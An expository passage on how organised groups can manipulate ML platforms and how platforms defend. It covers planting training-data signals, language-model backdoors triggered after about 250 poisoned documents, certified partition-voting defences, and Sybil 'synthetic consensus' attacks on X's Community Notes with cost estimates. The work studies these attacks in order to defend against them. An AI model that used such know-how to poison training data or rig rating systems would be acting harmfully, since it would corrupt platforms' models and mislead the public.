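Pooling data helped only a little in the car example. By the same counts as before, a collective that chooses the best rating for each version needs about 2.2% of users. A collective that plants Good everywhere also wins four of the versions at 2.2%, and needs 4% only for C4. Pooling would matter more if the second most common rating varied a lot between versions.

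Knowledge does not make up for a lack of control over the data, either. Gauthier and colleagues also tested members who could change a car's features but not its rating. Those who had rated their car Poor submitted the SUV, and the rest submitted a different car to avoid working against them. Even so, planting a Poor or Average rating on the SUV required a majority of all users.

### Are larger platforms more exposed?

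Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collectives. On their conference poster, they write more firmly that such platforms "face higher risks". They base this on comparing the planting guarantee on platforms with 500,000, one million and two million users. A collective with the same share of users had a better guarantee on a larger platform because it had more members and therefore better estimates.

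The guarantee is what the collective can prove in advance, though, and the comparison doesn't include the damage it actually does. Applying the paper's formula to its car data shows the difference:

| Users | Members needed to guarantee winning all five versions | Members needed to win them |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | about 82,000 (16%) | about 20,000 (3.9%) |
| 1,000,000 | about 134,000 (13%) | about 39,000 (3.9%) |
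| 2,000,000 | about 222,000 (11%) | about 78,000 (3.9%) |

The share needed to win is the same on all three platforms, so the number of people needed doubles when the number of users doubles. Even the number needed to guarantee success rises. A larger platform is more exposed only because a collective with a given share can be more confident of success before it acts. That may help with recruitment, since members who risk suspension will want to know whether the plan will work. But finding 222,000 willing people is presumably harder than finding 82,000.

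The language models that learned a trigger phrase from about 250 documents provide better evidence that size increases exposure. Souly and colleagues argue that such attacks become easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to insert text. Their argument is unrelated to better estimates, and it doesn't apply to the SUV, which thousands of ordinary users had already rated.

### When the assumptions fail

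The members' records are informative only if the members resemble everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a campaign against SUVs would probably attract people who don't own one and so have little data on how owners rate SUVs.

Battiloro and colleagues calculate the size of this effect from φ, the largest possible gap between how common any kind of record is among members and how common it is in the population. The collective's margin on each version falls by up to 2φ, and its guaranteed success rate falls by a further φ. Recruiting more people of the same kind reduces the Hoeffding errors but not these losses. In the car example with a million users, a gap of one percentage point would raise the share of users needed to guarantee all five versions from 13% to about a quarter, and a gap of five points would raise it to more than three quarters.

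These are worst cases for the guarantee, and the attack may be affected much less. Members who plant a signal submit the same records whatever they believe about the population, so a biased sample distorts only their forecast. It could, however, lead members who unplant a signal to choose the wrong rating.

The theorems also assume that the platform doesn't respond. With 4% of users in the collective, Poor ratings of this SUV would rise from 0.6% of all records to 4.6%. A platform that noticed the jump could discard those records or give them less weight, and the guarantee would no longer apply. A less exact classifier weakens the guarantee too. If ε were 1% instead of zero, the collective would need about 19% of users to be sure of all five versions.

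Finally, the theory requires a finite list of possible records, and in practice the list must be short. The SUV had only five versions because the members fixed every feature but one. If a signal left ten yes-or-no features free, there would be 1,024 versions, and each would make up about 0.1% of the altered records, assuming all were equally common. The collective would need about 25 million members to bring the Hoeffding errors below that level, and until then it could guarantee nothing. Continuous measurements may never repeat exactly, so the theory would need different mathematics to handle them.

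### What a platform gains by keeping secrets

The collective in this theory never sees the platform's model or anyone else's records. Secrecy about either does nothing to stop members from planting a signal, and they can choose a plan for unplanting from their own data. (Public code and data would help them further, as a later section explains.)

A platform could spoil the cartel's forecast by hiding its number of users, which members need to calculate their share. Gauthier and colleagues think this figure is usually public, like the number of people in an opinion poll. Hiding it might discourage a cautious group, but not one willing to act without a guarantee. In the simulation, a group willing to do so needed less than half as many members as a cautious one.

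A collective also can't learn what other collectives are planning from its members' own honest records. In Battiloro and colleagues' simulation of two collectives, one group needed at least 31,000 records for its guarantee when it knew its rival's plan. When it knew only a list of 15 plans the rival might be using, its estimate rose to between 33,200 and 64,800 records, depending on the combined size of the two groups. This uncertainty helps a platform only when there are several collectives.

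Keeping the decision rule secret can backfire. Ghalme and colleagues study people who learn a hidden rule from the results of others and then change their own features. In the earlier school example, a published bar of 149 books admitted exactly the families that started with at least 100. Suppose the school hides the bar, and families conclude from their friends' results that it is 145. A family with 100 books buys 45 more and is four short. The school rejects every family that started with 100 to 148 books, even though it wanted to admit all of them.

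Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the platform's error the *price of opacity*. It can be negative, since people's mistakes sometimes correct the platform's, but it was quite large in some of their tests, which included data on loan requests. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds a similar increase in error when a platform keeps updating a hidden rule and people respond to a weighted average of its past versions. The limit on the platform's mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weights, or tenfold if γ is 0.9.

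Both papers model people who respond individually to a rule, not a collective that alters the training data. But they do suggest who is harmed most when the rule is secret. In Ghalme and colleagues' loan data, hiding the rule could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes other work in which unequal access to such results led to unfair decisions between groups. A secret rule does the least harm to an organised group that pools its results.

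## Training methods that tolerate a corrupted fraction

Secrecy does little to stop an organised group, so a platform may do better to assume that some of its records are false and choose a training method that works anyway. Limits on one person's influence provide a guarantee for a single altered record, and that guarantee weakens with each additional one. The methods in this section instead provide a guarantee against groups from the outset, because they must tolerate any set of false records up to a stated number or share, however closely the people behind it cooperate.

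### Breakdown points

Suppose a delivery platform asks eleven drivers how many minutes they waited at a restaurant. The honest answers are 22, 23, 24, 26, 27, 28, 29, 30, 32, 33 and 34. The platform could summarise them by the mean, by the median, or by a trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest answers and averages the other seven. All three give 28. Now suppose that some of the drivers, starting with those who had the shortest waits, report 1,000 minutes instead:

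| False reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 | 117 | 29.3 | 29 |
| 2 | 206 | 30.4 | 30 |
| 3 | 294 | 169 | 32 |
| 5 | 471 | 447 | 34 |
| 6 | 560 | 586 | 1,000 |

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the fraction of corrupted data beyond which someone can move the result arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, because a single driver can move the mean any distance. It is 2/11, or 18%, for this trimmed mean. For the median it is 5/11, and it approaches 50% as the number of reports grows. No sensible estimator can do better than 50%, since liars who outnumber honest people can make the honest reports look like the false ones.

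Below the breakdown point, liars can still do limited damage. Five liars out of eleven move the median from 28 to 34, the longest honest wait, but can't push it any higher.

A high breakdown point also helps less when honest opinion is split. Suppose users rate a game either 0 or 1, and 52% choose 1. If 3% of all users switch from 1 to 0, the median rating drops from 1 to 0, while the mean falls only from 0.52 to 0.49. The median is more fragile than the mean here, even though it gave no group a reason to lie about the strictness of a filter.

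### An error that more data cannot remove

Suppose a collective writes 10% of the reviews on a site, and half of all the reviews are positive. If every member wrote a positive review, then 44.4% of the honest reviews are positive. If every member wrote a negative one, the figure is 55.6%. The platform sees the same reviews either way, so whatever estimate it gives will be wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points in one of the two cases. For a collective with a share α of the data, this unavoidable error is

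α / (2(1 − α)),

or slightly more than half of α when α is small. More reviews don't reduce it. With a million honest reviews, chance alone would typically make the estimate wrong by only 0.05 points.

For quantities such as waiting times, the unavoidable error also depends on what the platform knows about honest data. If it knows that honest waits follow a bell curve, it can use the median, which a collective of 1% can shift by only about 0.013 standard deviations. If it knows only the standard deviation, it can't rule out that 1% of honest drivers have extremely long waits, so it must allow for an error in the mean of at least 0.05 standard deviations, about four times as much.

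### False records that resemble an honest minority

Suppose 95% of drivers report waits of about 28 minutes and 5% report about an hour. The 5% might be bicycle couriers whom the restaurant serves last, or a collective exaggerating its waits to get higher pay for waiting. If they are couriers, the true average is about 29.6 minutes, and a platform that uses the median ignores their longer waits. If they are a collective, the true average is about 28 minutes, and a platform that uses the mean rewards the false reports.

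A training method that uses only the reports cannot get both cases right. The data are identical, so a method that discards the collective's reports also discards the couriers'. To tell them apart, the platform needs other information, such as location logs that show how long each driver was outside the restaurant.

The same applies to planted signals. If an odd phrase appears in 0.5% of résumés, always with the same skill, a collective may have inserted it, or it may be the name of a course that teaches that skill.

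### Training that protects minorities

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a small group whose records differ from the rest. *Distributionally robust* training is meant to prevent this by finding a model that does well on the actual data and on reweighted versions in which some groups count for more. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) examines how this method affects a collective that plants a signal.

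They measure a collective by its *effective size*, which is its share of the total weight instead of its share of the records. One method they tested, Just Train Twice, first trains a rough model. It then multiplies the weight of every record that this model got wrong by a factor λ and trains a second model on the reweighted data. The collective's effective size is

α_eff = α × (λP_C + 1 − P_C) / (λP + 1 − P),

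where P_C is the proportion of the collective's records that the rough model got wrong, and P is the same proportion for all records.

With λ = 20, a collective with 1% of the data has an effective size of 6.2% if the rough model gets 90% of the collective's records wrong but only 10% of all records. The method gives the collective extra weight, as it would a neglected minority, and makes it about six times as influential. If the collective has 20% of the data, the rough model will probably have learned the signal already and may get only 2% of the collective's records wrong. If it still gets 10% of all records wrong, the collective's effective size is 9.5%, less than half its real size.

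The experiments showed the same reversal. Ben-Dov and colleagues tested Just Train Twice and a related method, Learning from Failure, which trains two models at once and gives the second more of the records that the first gets wrong. They used a simple artificial data set and the CIFAR-10 photographs, in which the collective changed some pixel values too slightly to see. Small collectives did better against both methods than against ordinary training, and large ones did worse. The advantage disappeared when the collective held about 10% of the data on CIFAR-10 and about 20% on the artificial data set.

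Making training robust to one problem can therefore make it more vulnerable to another. Few real campaigns are likely to reach 10% of a large platform's data, so most would be small enough to benefit. By contrast, private training with clipping and noise makes it harder to plant a signal but can reduce accuracy for minorities.

A third method, CVaR-DRO, ignores the records in each batch on which the model already does best, so training keeps shifting its focus from one part of the data to another. In a test on photographs of birds, with a collective controlling 30% of the data, the planted signal went from almost complete success to almost none and back as training continued, so the result depended on when training stopped.

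Platforms usually decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate validation set. When this set contained none of the collective's records, stopping at the highest accuracy reduced the collective's success to zero. When the collective could also supply validation records, its share of the validation set mattered far more than its share of the training data. With ordinary training, its share of the training data mattered more. A platform that uses a method like CVaR-DRO therefore has good reason to build its validation set from records it trusts. The set also has to include honest minorities, or the platform may reject the version of the model that serves them best.

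Later work raises a similar concern about defences used after training. In *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), users pool a model's answers to their queries and work out a change to their inputs that corrects the model's mistakes about those users. The platform's defences could prevent this, but they made the model less accurate. The paper leaves open whether such defences block people correcting errors more than people with malicious aims.

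### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The median protects a single number. A platform can give a classifier similar protection by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a version that works with neural networks and gives a proof for each prediction:

1. A fixed formula assigns each record to one of k parts, based only on the record's own content.
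2. The platform trains one model on each part. It fixes the order of the records and all random choices in advance, so the same part always produces the same model.
3. Each model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a résumé, and 640 choose "web developer" while 360 choose "designer". Adding or removing one training record changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the lead of 280 by at most two. After 139 additions or removals, the worst possible result is 501 to 499, so the prediction is still "web developer". On a platform with a million records, 139 records are 0.014% of the total.

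Rewriting a record can do more damage than adding one, because the new content may assign the record to a different part. A rewrite counts as one removal and one addition, so it can change two votes and reduce the lead by four. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 69 rewritten records. A Sybil operator would need to add at least 140 records to overturn it, but a collective whose members rewrite their own records might need only 70.

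A platform could close this gap by assigning records to models by account number, which members can't change. All the records in one account would then affect a single model, and the vote would withstand manipulation by any 139 people, however many records each had.

The proof holds whatever the altered records contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also applies when someone adds a trigger to the input the model classifies. A planted phrase is such a trigger, so the guarantee covers later résumés that contain the phrase.

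Partition voting also limits the influence of honest records. A new pattern that occurs in 300 honest résumés can reach at most 300 of the 1,000 models, and the other 700 can outvote them. The method protects the platform from a small collective by making it slow to learn from any small group.

A wide margin is no evidence that the data are clean, either. If 700 false records had produced the 640 votes, the platform would calculate the same tolerance of 139. The proof is useful only if the platform has reason to believe that the number of false records is within that tolerance.

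### How much tampering the proofs allow

Levine and Feizi tested their method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. In the table below, the tolerance is the number of records that can be added or removed while the vote stays provably correct for half of the test images.

| Data set | Parts | Records per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerance | Share of training data |
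|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 | 0.85% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 0.01% |

With k parts, the tolerance can never exceed k/2, so a platform needs many parts to resist a large group. But more parts leave fewer records for each model. A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples, and 3,000 such models vote well even though each is right only half the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and when Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts, the vote was right for only 45% of images, so it could be provably correct for no more than that.

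*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the tolerance by using each record to train several models. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n honest records to predict correctly, then no method trained on N records can tolerate many more than N/n false ones. If a learner needs 1,000 honest photographs and the training set has 50,000, the limit would be about 50 false ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, and a platform could improve its tolerance substantially only by finding models that learn from fewer examples.

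One way to do that is to trust part of the data. Levine and Feizi also considered attackers who can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the tolerance on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 392 false labels, or 0.8% of the training set, and accuracy was 89%. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, a specialised version withstood 5,952 false labels out of 13,007.

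These proofs assume that a single false label is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote, then find the fewest that could overturn the overall result. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, so three votes have to change to produce a tie. If it takes 70 false labels to change the vote of each of the eight majority models, the result withstands 209 false labels, while the older proof would guarantee at most three.

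Far fewer parts are then enough. In one set-up on CIFAR-10, the median tolerance was 219 false labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 was still provably correct for some images with 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real ones approximate. The medians also leave out images that the models misclassify, so 219 isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure of 392. One setting that makes the calculation manageable may reduce accuracy on clean data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider the results competitive.

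More importantly, the improvement covers only false labels, so it doesn't apply to members who rewrite their résumés or submit a different car. The paper still describes partition methods as the state of the art for arbitrary changes. The highest tolerance for such changes in the table above is 0.85% of the data, on the easiest task, while the collectives that Gauthier and colleagues simulated succeeded with about 3 to 5%.

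The proofs are cautious in that they consider each prediction separately, as if an attacker could choose a new set of false records for every test image. A collective submits one set and usually wants it to affect many people. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition voting to language models by treating each next word or word fragment as a vote. It also calculates a joint limit, the minimum proportion of a group of predictions that must stay correct when the same set of K changes applies to all of them. This limit can be more favourable to the platform if overturning different predictions would require changes to different parts of the data.

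### Grouping records by person

A platform usually knows which account each record came from, and this can reduce the unavoidable error. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) introduced the basic problem, in which each user supplies a batch of k records. Most batches are honest, but a fraction may contain anything, and the platform has to estimate how common each kind of record is among honest users.

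Suppose every user writes 100 reviews, half of honest reviews are positive, and 10% of users collude by writing only positive ones. If the platform pools all the reviews, the share of positive ones rises from 50% to 55%. If it instead calculates each user's share and takes the median, the colluders shift the result by only about 0.7 points, because honest users' shares vary by chance with a standard deviation of just five points. With 10,000 reviews per user, the shift would be about 0.07 points.

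The improvement comes from the consistency of honest batches. The larger a batch is, the less chance affects it, and the less room a colluder has to differ from everyone else without losing influence. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) proves that an algorithm can keep its error, with high probability, to at most a constant multiple of

δ + α^(1 − 1/t) × √(t/k).

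Here δ measures how much honest users differ from one another, and t is a whole number of at least 4 that the platform chooses. A larger t reduces the effect of a small collective but requires far more data and computing time. Only the second term shrinks as users supply more records.

In practice δ, the difference among honest users, may matter most. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) allows for honest users who differ slightly, but reviewers can differ a great deal, since some may be generous and others strict. If their underlying shares of positive reviews have a standard deviation of ten points, the colluders in the example shift the median by 1.6 points. They would still shift it by 1.4 points with unlimited reviews from each user.

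These limits hold even if the false batches collude, provided that they remain a minority. Colluders can still shift the result within the limits. If each writes 55 positive reviews out of 100 instead of 50, the overall share of positive reviews rises by half a point. Checking accounts one at a time would find nothing unusual, because the evidence exists only in what the accounts have in common.

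Grouping posts by user helps against some planted signals. Suppose a phrase occurs in 0.1% of ordinary posts, and every user has written 100 posts. If a collective of 1% of users puts the phrase in half of its posts, its uses outnumber the ordinary ones by about five to one. If the platform counts each user only once, the collective is outnumbered, because over 9% of honest users have used the phrase at least once. But if nobody else uses the phrase, honest users' posts contain no evidence about it, and grouping makes no difference. Grouping also doesn't prevent a Sybil operator with 1,000 accounts from counting as 1,000 users.

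## Requiring agreement among people who usually disagree

Even if a platform counts each user once, a large enough group can still outvote everyone else. A *bridging algorithm* removes most of the advantage of size because it ranks an item by whether people who usually disagree approve of it, instead of by how many people do. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows a note to the public only if its ratings meet the algorithm's standard.

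The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter, and used a simple majority rule. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform switched to a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022. Meta built its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads from X's public code, as the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains. (Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions.)

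### The rating model

The algorithm turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

X's Community Notes algorithm takes only the ratings as input. It estimates the other numbers, including viewpoints and each note's helpfulness, by making its predicted ratings as close as possible to the actual ones, with a penalty for large values. A viewpoint is a single number, and raters who tend to disagree get opposite signs. X shows a note if its helpfulness exceeds about 0.40.

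Take a simplified case with no penalty, in which every rater's viewpoint is fixed at +1 or −1 and the mean and leniency add up to 0.5. If everyone at +1 rates a note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, the model has to satisfy two equations:

0.5 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint = 1

0.5 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint = 0

The solution gives the note a helpfulness of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so in the model the raters' viewpoints account for all of the approval. If both sides rate the note 1, its helpfulness is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0, so X would show it.

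The number of raters on each side doesn't appear in these equations. When opinion within a side is mixed, only that side's average counts:

helpfulness = (average rating at +1 + average rating at −1) / 2 − 0.5.

| Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Overall approval | Helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all approve | 100, none approve | 50% | 0 | No |
| 9,900, all approve | 100, none approve | 99% | 0 | No |
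| 100, all approve | 100, of whom 85 approve | 92.5% | 0.425 | Yes |
| 100, all approve | 100, all approve | 100% | 0.5 | Yes |

Adding 9,800 supporters at +1 raises overall approval to 99% but leaves helpfulness at zero. For helpfulness to exceed 0.40, the two averages must add up to more than 1.8, so even a note with unanimous support on one side needs approval from more than 80% of the other. In this simplified case, the algorithm has a group guarantee that doesn't weaken as the group grows. However many people join a bloc at +1, they can't get a note shown if the raters at −1 reject it.

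The penalty matters when only one side has rated a note. If everyone with a viewpoint of +1 approves and nobody at −1 has rated it, the model could attribute the ratings to helpfulness, viewpoint or both. X penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so in this example about five sixths of the approval goes to viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness is about 0.08 however many people approve. The protection is weaker against raters nearer the middle, who could raise helpfulness to 0.28 if they all had a viewpoint of 0.4. X also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of zero.

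### Each side gets a veto

A bloc on one side can't get a note shown alone, but it can get one removed. Suppose 100 raters on each side approve of a note, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.5. If 26 hostile raters at −1 then join in, that side's average falls to 0.79 and the note's helpfulness falls just below 0.40. (In some cases X keeps showing a note until it falls below 0.39, which would take 29 hostile raters.)

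CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes one such attempt by Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel that had more than 160,000 subscribers and an X account of the same name. One of its X posts made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note on the post earned "Helpful" status in about three hours. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because a note that becomes visible also attracts new ratings from ordinary contributors, some of whom may dislike it.

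One side can also block a correction without coordinating. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a conservative candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870 votes in that round of counting, but an automated feed had shown the other candidates' totals a minute before his. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that contributors submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim. Many people rated the notes, but X showed none of them because raters with different viewpoints did not agree.

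Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, argues that the requirement lets partisans block accurate information. He writes on behalf of professional fact-checkers, who compete with such systems for the platforms' money, but the Los Angeles case supports his argument. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false posts it identified about the 2026 US midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. This broader figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate posts whose notes met opposition from posts for which nobody wrote a good note in time.

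### Accounts that only appear to disagree

The protection against one-sided blocs depends on the platform knowing which side each rater is on. Suppose 100 raters at +1 approve of a note and ten at −1 reject it. Adding another thousand supporters at +1 would change nothing, but adding 41 supporters at −1 would lift that side's average above 0.80 and get the note shown.

X and Meta infer viewpoints entirely from past ratings, and contributors on X can choose which notes they rate. Anyone who controls several accounts can therefore give them rating histories that make them look like opponents. When the accounts later approve of the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and xAI presented at ICML, calls the result "synthetic consensus".

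They tested the idea offline on a copy of X's public data from January 2025, with about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. In their simulation, 100 accounts acquired viewpoints spread between −0.4 and 0.4, within the real users' range of about −1 to 1. The researchers then took notes less than two weeks old, since X locks the status of older ones, and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to rise above 0.40.

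The table shows the share of notes for which fewer than ten ratings were enough:

| Notes with a helpfulness below | Viewpoints between −0.4 and 0.4 | Viewpoints between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "Not Helpful" line) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes not above the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that up to 10.7% of below-median notes with at least ten ratings could be pushed over the threshold in this way. That figure applies if the accounts have the most extreme viewpoints found among real users. For the viewpoints the simulated accounts actually reached, it is 7.0%.

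The notes at risk mostly had a fair amount of support already. None of the notes below the "Not Helpful" line could be rescued with so few ratings, and notes with many ratings were generally harder to move. A low score isn't evidence that a note is false. X had left 88% of all notes in "Needs More Ratings", where an accurate note can stay for lack of agreement. The percentages therefore measure how easily a group could override the algorithm's decision, not how often it could spread a falsehood.

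Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's helpfulness score. The algorithm in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at zero as the score. If raters near −0.5 all approve of a note and one at −1 rejects it, the line slopes up towards the middle, so its height at zero increases. This is somewhat reasonable, since a note that annoys only the most extreme raters might appeal to moderates, but no moderate has rated this one. A rater who wants to block such a note would do better to rate it helpful, so the algorithm isn't strategyproof even for one person.

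### Real groups with mixed views

The attacker in the paper is a Sybil operator, since it controls all the accounts. A collective of real people may not need to invent rating histories. Fans of a singer, or employees of a company, can hold opposing political views and still want the same note shown. Their ratings would count as agreement across the political divide because their past disagreements were genuine.

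The algorithm is open to such groups because it represents each rater's viewpoint with a single number. That number reflects whichever disagreement best explains the ratings, which on X is usually political. The Oversight Board points out that this could work badly in countries with several important divisions, such as religion, caste and language. Two large groups that disagree about politics may share a prejudice against a minority, and the algorithm could then treat a note hostile to that minority as having support from opposing sides, even if no one coordinated the ratings.

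Describing each rater's viewpoint with several numbers might reduce the problem. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses one number to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra numbers might capture differences in taste, such as a liking for humour, so that the algorithm would look for agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't.

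### The price of an attack and X's response

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

cost = analysis + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating).

X's code and data are public, so the analysis costs almost nothing. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes ten seconds of work, worth about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Any account can rate any note, so each rating needs only one account. Ten ratings from ten accounts would cost about $30.50.

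This estimate is probably too low, even at the paper's own prices, because it counts only the ratings of the target note. The time spent building the accounts' histories would add about $50 in the simulation, and X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. The total would still be small for a company or a government, and an operator could reuse the accounts. Reuse is risky, though, because X looks for accounts that rate together (see the next section) and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The rule that a note needs four "Helpful" ratings from each side hardly hinders this attack, because the accounts already appear to be on both sides.

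Most ways of making manipulation harder would also affect honest contributors. Stricter identity checks would exclude some of them, and a higher threshold would delay good notes or keep them hidden. The researchers therefore chose to reduce the group's control over which notes its accounts rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It now calculates a second score from those requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't show the note.

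The paper illustrates the benefit with a random sample of 1% of contributors. An operator would then need about 100 accounts for each rating that counts, so ten ratings would take 1,000 accounts and cost about $3,000. This hundredfold increase was calculated from the cost formula, not measured in a test of the filter against attackers. Random sampling also hinders a collective of real people, because an organiser can't choose which members X will ask.

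The paper's percentages cover only the core rating model, not X's other safeguards, which could make an attack considerably harder. But the researchers added ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective at each step, and a more thorough search might find an attack that needs fewer. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. They had an interest in presenting the system as repaired, although they also published a weakness in their own product.

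### Sabotage in a simulated community

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied groups that want to keep good notes hidden. Because nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve to appear, the researchers simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They gave every note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and generated about 1.8 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's. They then ran X's public algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

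Even with only honest raters and no polarisation, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the notes that should have been published. Much of the problem seems to be missing ratings, because the algorithm missed only 1.3% in a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes.

The researchers then replaced some honest raters with two kinds of saboteurs. *Indiscriminate* saboteurs gave bad ratings to any note that deserved publication. *Coordinated* saboteurs gave bad ratings only to deserving notes with one particular viewpoint, and rated everything else honestly.

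| | Indiscriminate | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters at which the system failed | about 12% | about 20% |
| Deserving notes with the targeted viewpoint | none published | none published |
| Deserving notes with the other viewpoint | none published | unaffected |

The coordinated group had to be larger mainly because its members attacked only half of the deserving notes, so each did less damage. When the group made up 20% of raters, about 10% of all ratings on deserving notes were false, similar to the roughly 12% for the indiscriminate group at the point of failure.

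It is less obvious why the targeted notes survived until 20% of their raters were saboteurs, when 12% was enough in the other case. Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a filter that discards raters whose ratings match the final decision less than two thirds of the time. Once there are enough saboteurs to influence the decisions, the filter no longer catches them. But the paper's supplement reports much the same results with the filter switched off, so there must be another cause.

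The algorithm may have treated the indiscriminate saboteurs as a separate side. If enough raters reject every good note, their disagreement with honest raters may explain more of the variation in ratings than politics does. The algorithm would then publish only notes that the saboteurs supported. This would also explain why every published note fell short of the standard, since the saboteurs rated those notes honestly. Coordinated saboteurs differ from honest raters on fewer notes, so it would take more of them to have the same effect.

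The word "coordinated" is slightly misleading here, because the simulated raters don't communicate in either case and each follows a fixed rule. The two groups differ in what they target. At 12% of raters, the indiscriminate saboteurs disabled the whole system, while the coordinated ones only partly suppressed the notes they targeted. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that a coordinated group does more damage than the same number of people acting separately. Selective damage may still be worse for public debate, because the system continues to correct one side but not the other.

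Selective sabotage is also easier to notice in principle. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%, while the share for other notes rose slightly. But the platform can see this only if it knows which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of that became less accurate as errors increased. Removing suspicious raters is not a simple fix, because most of the raters that the filter discarded in the coordinated case were honest.

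The 20% figure applies to raters with no political polarisation and no preference for rating notes from one side. With different combinations of these tendencies, the share of coordinated saboteurs needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes varied from 5% to 19%. The 12% figure is less reliable because it comes from a single simulation at each setting, while the coordinated results are averages over 100 simulations.

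These are shares of all raters, who in the simulation don't choose which notes they see, whereas a real group can concentrate on one note. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, so about 18 people would make up a fifth of the ratings on a typical note. The Telegram channel's audience is far larger than that, although only those who had signed up as contributors could rate.

### Publishing the code and data

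X publishes the algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit them, with ratings appearing after a 48-hour delay. Both studies relied on this openness, and the collaboration behind *Gaming Consensus* led X to add a safeguard before the paper came out.

The same material also helps manipulators, who can use it to run the algorithm, estimate viewpoints and see how close a note is to the threshold. Selvam and colleagues therefore estimate that analysis costs an attacker almost nothing. They note that popular recommendation systems, such as Netflix's and Amazon's, reveal much less. The 48-hour delay prevents a group from following ratings as they arrive, but a note's status can change for two weeks. A longer delay would hide recent ratings of notes whose status can still change, though older data would still show how the algorithm generally responds.

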